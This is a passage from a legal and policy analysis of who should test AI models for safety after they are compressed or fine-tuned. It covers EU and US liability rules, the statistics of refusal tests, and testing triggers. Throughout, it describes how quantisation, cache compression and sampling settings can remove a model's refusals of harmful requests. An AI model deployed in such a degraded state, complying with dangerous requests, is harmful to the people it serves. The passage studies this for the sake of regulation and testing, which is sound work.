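The patient has to prove the defect but has no access to B's calibration text or C's test results. Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

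This presumption doesn't cover tests that never took place, because C cannot disclose results that don't exist. But missing tests can damage C's case in other ways. Article 10(4) helps patients who face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its cause because of technical complexity. If they show that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court presumes it. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the patient to explain how the AI works.

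C can rebut the presumption with evidence. If C had run 10,000 recorded nights through both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions and found no difference, it could show that compression probably wasn't the cause. Without those results, C has only its general quality scores. It could run the tests after the accident, but a judge may trust the results less, and C would need to have kept the exact version that was running that morning.

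Tests matter even more to the companies further up the chain, because they have to prove their own defences. A can show that the defect arose later only if it knows how its 16-bit model handled similar readings. B needs test results from before it converted the model, so that it can compare them with later results and show that the fault came from A.

A separate presumption of defect applies when a product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. From August 2028, a high-risk monitor must meet the AI Act's requirements for testing, accuracy and logs. If C sold a new design after that date without testing the 4-bit model, the patient could use the breach to establish the defect. Recital 46 expressly includes products that lack the logging the law requires. No comparable rule requires anyone to test a 4-bit home assistant's refusals, so people it harms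 will find this presumption harder to use.

The patient might want to sue B as well as C, because the directive regulates disclosure by defendants and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If B is not a defendant, the patient may not be able to obtain its conversion records.

National laws will differ here too. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's only lets them decide how a company presents evidence it already has. Lanphear and colleagues at Reed Smith note that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties might be enough. They doubt that the directive allows this and expect victims to sue where the rules suit them best, though they write mainly for companies that defend such claims.

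### What remains for fault law

The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, including negligence claims. These can cover losses that the directive does not, such as damage to a company's property, although countries differ on whether a careless company must compensate for purely financial loss. Someone who suffers discrimination may also have a claim under equality law.

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that a particular company acted carelessly and that this caused the harm, which is difficult when four companies have changed the same model. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier by setting rules for disclosing evidence about high-risk systems and presuming that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc,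 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

EU lawmakers still disagree about whether new liability rules are needed. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for them, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Her answer is incomplete because the Act regulates how companies build and sell AI but does not give an injured person a right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discuss the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies.

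Published research could also matter in negligence cases. A judge deciding whether B was careless would ask what a reasonable company in its position would have done. The more studies show that compression can remove refusals, the harder it becomes for B to defend publishing a 4-bit model it never tested.

### How American law compares

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and varies by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary from 1998, makes a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product and the combination was defective and caused the harm. Under the second rule, B would face a greater risk of liability if it helped C fit the model to the monitor than if C just downloaded the file. That could discourage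 B from helping, much as the duty to share information might in Europe.

Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone else substantially changed the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the resulting injury on a design-defect claim. The same court limited that decision in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), holding that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users of the danger of removing the safety guard. A developer that knows people will quantise its model might likewise have to warn them that quantisation can stop it refusing harmful requests, even if the developer is not responsible for the quantisation.

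The best-known ruling on an upstream AI supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother in Florida sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, including the claim against Google as a component manufacturer. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

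The ruling is a limited guide to what A might face. At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and they described a much closer relationship between the companies than the one between A and C, who may never have been in contact. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

Congress could remove some of these differences with a federal rule. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and allow victims to sue developers in federal court. A company that deploys a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

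## Where safety testing should attach

No EU rule expressly requires anyone to check whether a home assistant still refuses dangerous requests after B has compressed its model. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the original developer to test compressed versions before release, requiring whoever changes a model to test the effect, or requiring the company that sells the device to test exactly what it ships. They could also require every company in the chain to run the same test on its own version.

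### The original developer

A single round of tests by A could protect everyone who later uses its model. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) uses the idea of the "least-cost avoider" from the economic analysis of law, under which a duty belongs with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It defends broad duties for developers of general-purpose models on this basis, so that one developer acts instead of a thousand downstream companies. The argument extends easily to compression, because A already has safety tests and the staff to run them, and it knows which 4-bit formats people will use. If the model refuses far fewer harmful requests in one of those formats, A can retrain it before anyone downloads it.

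*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) similarly recommends that any law requiring developers to reduce the risks of their models also cover the risks from likely modifications. A developer could build in a safety margin and publish the limits within which its results hold. The paper cites American rules on food additives, under which the manufacturer must tell food companies how to use an additive safely. In the same way, A's model card could state that its refusal results hold down to 5 bits in a named format, and that A has tested nothing smaller.

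But A can test only the versions it anticipates. Williams and colleagues also warn that a heavy duty on developers would tempt them to forbid all modifications, and that a developer could evade a ban on certain changes by setting up a subsidiary to make them. Many of the controls they list, such as monitoring customers and withdrawing access, are impractical once anyone can download the weights. An open-weight developer can still test common formats before release, because this doesn't require knowing who the users are.

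### The company that makes the change

B has both versions of the model and knows exactly how they differ, so it is well placed to compare them. Other industries already have similar requirements. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. A generic drug maker must show that its product is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could likewise be required to show that its version meets the original model's safety benchmarks.

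They would not impose this on every modifier, because there are thousands, from multinationals to hobbyists. Under their tentative scheme, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was regulated. The modifier must also have significantly altered the safeguards "intentionally or knowingly", or have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

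B would probably fall outside the scheme, because A's 8-billion-weight model might be too small to be covered and B did not set out to weaken the model's refusals. The scheme could also reward B for testing less, since B would then know less about the risks. An explicit warning from A would help, because Williams and colleagues count a developer's warning as a reason to believe that a change is risky. Even if B is diligent, it can test only general behaviour, because it doesn't know what the final product will be.

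### The company that sells the device

EU product law mostly puts testing on C's device. This makes technical sense because the device is the first place where the model, chip, settings and surrounding software are combined.

A test of B's file alone can miss safety problems that arise when the model runs. A running language model stores intermediate results about the conversation so far in the KV cache, which the software can also compress. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) warns that a model could pass standard evaluations and then become less safe when a company compresses this cache in deployment. B's weights would be unchanged, so only a test under C's settings would reveal the problem.

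How the product uses the model also matters. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) found that lightly compressed models could pass quality checks but still invent steps in a procedure when acting as agents. It recommends separate approvals for a compressed model and for an agent built on it.

The weakness of testing by C is that C may find a fault it cannot explain or repair. If 50 manufacturers use B's file, all 50 will repeat much the same refusal test. A person who downloads the file straight to a laptop has no device maker to test it.

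### The same test at every step

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", which divides testing between the original developer and the modifier. The developer tests its model with standard benchmarks and records the results. The modifier runs the same tests on the changed model, compares the results, and then adds tests for the intended use. Williams and colleagues propose compatible voluntary guidance, under which developers would provide or recommend tests for modified versions.

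In the invented chain, A would publish its prompts, scoring rules and 16-bit results. B would rerun the tests at 4 bits, D after fine-tuning, and C on the finished device before adding its recorded nights. If the model refused 95% of harmful requests before D's fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, everyone would know to examine the fine-tuning.

This only works if the original is still available. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. If a developer did not deposit its model, the law could presume that a harmful output came from the original until the developer showed otherwise. The developer could do so with documents or by giving evidence in confidence to a neutral third party, so it would not have to publish a secret model.

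The companies would also have to agree on the details of the test. Chen and colleagues made even an uncompressed model much less safe just by changing how randomly it picked its words. If A and B use different settings, they could mistake the effect of the settings for the effect of B's rounding.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose A's model refuses 95% of harmful requests and B wants to know whether its version has dropped to 90%. By convention, B might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of prompts for each version is then approximately:

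(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The second measures how much the two refusal rates vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the fall B wants to detect, so detecting a smaller fall takes far more prompts.

| Refusal rate before and after | Prompts for each version |
|---|---|
| 95% and 83% | about 100 |
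| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 95% and 93% | about 2,200 |

A test with 100 prompts, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, would detect a fall from 95% to 90% only about 27% of the time. But a fairly small test would detect the large losses that Kadadekar found, which ranged from 12 to 68 points.

A shared set of prompts makes the comparison more efficient because B can see which individual answers changed. If 6% of the answers change from refusal to compliance and 1% change the other way, about 220 prompts are enough to detect the 5-point fall in the refusal rate.

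### Why one developer cannot test everything

Suppose A offers 10 models, which people run at 4 bit-widths, using 5 conversion toolchains, on 20 chips. That makes 10 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 4,000 combinations. To test each combination with 430 prompts, A would have to collect and score 1.72 million answers.

Running time is not the main obstacle to testing all 4,000 combinations. At 16 tokens per second, the speed Qualcomm lists for an 8-billion-weight model on its newest phone chip, 430 answers of 100 tokens take about 45 minutes. If every combination ran at that speed, testing them all would take about 3,000 hours, or just over six days with one device for each of the 20 chips.

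But this covers only one test of refusals in one language. A would also need access to every chip and toolchain, and would have to start again whenever a vendor updated its software. The count leaves out the calibration text, which B can choose freely, as well as cache compression, early exit and every fine-tuned version, and including them would make the list endless.

Mass testing also produces many wrong results. Even if compression had changed nothing, about 200 of the 4,000 comparisons would raise a false alarm, and in half of those the compressed version would seem to refuse less often. If the refusal rate really had dropped from 95% to 90% in 400 versions, the test would miss about 80 of them. A would have to repeat the tests that raised alarms to rule out false ones, and use more prompts to miss fewer real drops.

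A should do some testing even though it cannot test everything, because the work is much more manageable if the companies divide it. A could test its 10 models at 4 bit-widths with one common toolchain, which makes 40 versions and 17,200 answers. B would cover its own toolchain and chips, and C would test the one build it sells.

### What should trigger a test

A law that makes modifiers test their changes has to specify which changes require testing. The main possible criteria are the amount of computing used, the type of change and the measured change in the model's behaviour.

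| Trigger | Cost of applying it | Predictability | Evasion | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Very low | High | Easy, by stopping below the limit or splitting the work | Poor, because cheap conversions can remove refusals |
| Type of change | Low | High if the list is clear | Possible with a technique that is not on the list | Moderate, because it treats safe and unsafe conversions alike |
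| Measured change in behaviour | High, because someone has to test first | Low until the results are in | Possible with too few or too easy prompts | Good, but only for the behaviour tested |

A computing threshold is attractive because a company can work out whether it will cross it before starting work. Hacker and Holweg accept the Commission's one-third threshold as a clear starting point, although they call such thresholds crude. CERRE warns that computing may soon become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and small specialised models improve. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using more computing when the model answers. A company that only compresses a model hardly needs to evade the one-third threshold, because ordinary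 quantisation uses millions of times less computing than the threshold allows.

Safety testing could be required for listed types of change, which would cover quantisation if it were on the list. European drug regulators similarly require manufacturers only to notify them of minor changes to a medicine, but to get approval for major ones. *Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk AI systems into categories such as purpose, training data and human oversight. But categories give companies a reason to choose a technique for how the law classifies it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that adjusts a model through its prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so it can deny having substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

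Categories also don't reflect the size of the effect. In Kadadekar's tests, some conversions barely changed refusal rates and others removed most refusals. A rule covering all quantisation would apply to both, while one covering only changes to the weights would exclude cache compression and early exit.

Measuring how a model's behaviour has changed addresses the problem directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. Testers can compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that cancel out in an average, as some of the lost and gained refusals did in Li and colleagues' tests.

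Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide how much change to a model is too much. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example report in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report notes that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so the result can inform a legal judgment but not settle it.

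The wording of the pass mark affects how thoroughly companies test. Suppose B passes unless its test shows a statistically significant fall in refusals. B tests each version on 100 prompts, and refusals drop from 95 to 90. The true change could plausibly range from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12, so the fall isn't significant and B passes. Testing on more prompts would have made B more likely to fail, so the rule discourages thorough testing.

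A better rule would require B to show that any loss is smaller than a fixed limit, such as 5 points. B would then fail, because its results on 100 prompts can't rule out a loss of 12 points. If the two versions are equally safe, testing each on about 300 prompts would give B an 80% chance of passing.

### Combining the triggers

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could be harmed and how. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. However, a substantial modification would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release instead of the full duties of a model provider. A minor modification would require only the review and some documentation.

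This works well for changes whose dangers are visible in advance, such as fine-tuning on hate speech, but it is less reliable for compression. Their list of modifications includes distillation, which they treat as creating a new model, but not quantisation or pruning. An engineer at B who reviewed the consequences of rounding without knowing the published experiments might reasonably conclude that it adds no new knowledge or purpose, and B would then never run the test that would reveal the lost refusals.

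Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which every fine-tuning counts as substantial unless tests show that the risk has not materially changed. They rejected it as too burdensome for small companies. Their objection is strong if the tests must cover every risk, but weaker if a conversion requires testing with only a few hundred prompts.

A regulator could then use the type of change to decide who runs a short test, and the result of that test to decide who runs a long one. Kadadekar's check on the wording of refusals would have let about half of the compressed versions skip a full safety test without missing a dangerous one. A regulator would have to recalibrate the check for other tools, but a short test of this kind would cost far less than a full evaluation of every file.

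### Approving a compression step in advance

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system has to wait for a new certificate, in addition to testing the change. A company that updates its model every few months would want to settle as much as possible beforehand.

American medical device law offers a way to do this. Since the end of 2022, it has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The AI Act's exception for changes that a provider planned in the initial assessment could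 serve a similar purpose in Europe.

For C's monitor, a plan to compress the summary model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What C might write |
|---|---|
| Description | C will convert the model from 8 bits to 4 with one named version of B's toolchain and a fixed calibration text |
| Protocol | C will run both versions on the same recorded falls in oxygen, on the monitor's own chip, and will keep the old version if the new one fails |
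| Impact assessment | The new version could omit falls, invent readings or take longer to write a summary |

C also needs a measured limit. Suppose the summary may omit at most one fall in 1,000, and the current version omits one in 2,000. If a 4-bit version passes by omitting no more than 10 of 10,000 recorded falls, a version with a true omission rate of 12 in 10,000, which is over the limit, would still pass by luck about a third of the time.

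To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, C could allow only 4 omissions in 10,000 recorded falls. But a version exactly as good as the current one would omit 5 on average, so it would fail more than half the time. With 30,000 falls, C could allow 20 omissions, and an equally good version would pass about nine times in ten. A plan with strict limits therefore favours companies with a lot of data.

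Some plans would approve a procedure that C or D repeats, such as fine-tuning the model every quarter. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, show why one good result is not enough to approve such a procedure. They fine-tuned nine models to detect false answers, using 36 setups, and ran each setup 59 times with different random starting points. One setup averaged 0.884, above the pass mark of 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs fell below it.

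Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that reports how many runs a company made, how many failed and how high the true failure rate could be. If no run fails, 22 runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the procedure fails at most 10% of the time, because a procedure that failed 10% of the time would have just under a 10% chance (0.9²²) of producing 22 good runs in a row. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing a rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459.

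C would learn nothing from a simple conversion repeated this way, because the same weights and settings produce the same file every time. Repetition helps when the result depends partly on chance, as it does in retraining or when B draws a fresh calibration sample. But it can take a lot of computing time. The fine-tuning in Tan and colleagues' experiment took 14.5 hours, so 59 runs would occupy one graphics card for about five weeks.

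The results also don't carry over to new data. One of Choi and colleagues' setups never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. If D starts fine-tuning on summaries from a children's ward, C should not assume that the old approval still covers the new model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They know of no technique that can set limits in advance on how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they don't expect one soon. C's plan can get around this because it commits C to testing the 4-bit model and keeping the old version if the new one fails, rather than predicting that the new one will be safe. But the plan covers only what C thought to measure. A 4-bit model might report every fall in oxygen correctly but start inventing doses of medicine.

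### Costs and access to tests

Small firms have good reason to fear a general testing duty. The 45-minute refusal test is manageable for a start-up, and a graphics card would run it much faster. But someone also has to choose the prompts, check the scoring and decide what to do about a bad result. A volunteer who posts 20 versions of every new model would face 15 hours of testing on a phone for each one, though the files took minutes to make.

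Hacker and Holweg would let small firms that customise existing models use a lighter procedure, with consequence scanning, codes of conduct and ready-made templates. They would leave liability unchanged, which seems right because a patient's injury is just as serious when the company is small. For compression, though, a template that requires only a description would miss the main danger. A free tool that ran a standard test and filled in the form would be more useful than an exemption.

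Access to the tests is a separate problem. Anyone can download general sets of harmful requests, but a developer may not want to publish its questions about biological weapons. Published prompts also become less useful over time, because a company can train its model to refuse those exact requests. A could publish part of its test and give the rest to an independent laboratory, which would run B's file and report only the scores. That would cost more and take longer, so it makes most sense for widely used files and for models with dangerous abilities.

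### Models that nobody can follow

An open-weight developer doesn't know who has changed its model, and those who change it have no clear duty to tell the developer. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require modifiers to report changes promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. A developer can do this with a large customer but not with thousands of anonymous users.

EU food law suggests a more modest approach, which Williams and colleagues also discuss. Every food business must be able to identify who supplied it with a product and whom it supplied in turn. A cannot identify everyone it supplies if it lets anyone download its weights, but B can always identify its source. If every converted file recorded its source, method and test results, C could still trace the model back to A. C could also use the record to see which earlier results it could reuse.

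### When everyone is responsible

The more companies share a duty, the easier it is for each to assume that another has done the work. A might say that it tested the 16-bit model, B that it only converted a file, C that it bought a finished component, and D that it only wrote an app. Unclear law makes this worse. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that vague definitions make it unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

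Developers rarely report training failures voluntarily. Choi and colleagues examined 300 popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 296 of which had a model card. None of the cards reported how often training failed, and only three gave results from more than one training run. The company that trains a model is in the best position to count the failures, but other people suffer the consequences.

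A shared system therefore needs a rule for missing tests. The law could hold the company that sells the finished product responsible unless an earlier company has given it a valid test result for the same file and settings. C would then have a reason to prefer suppliers that test, and B would have a commercial reason to test.

That rule would not help people who download a model directly, since nobody sells them a product. The sites that host the files could require a test result or label untested versions clearly. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosting sites should have legal duties of their own.
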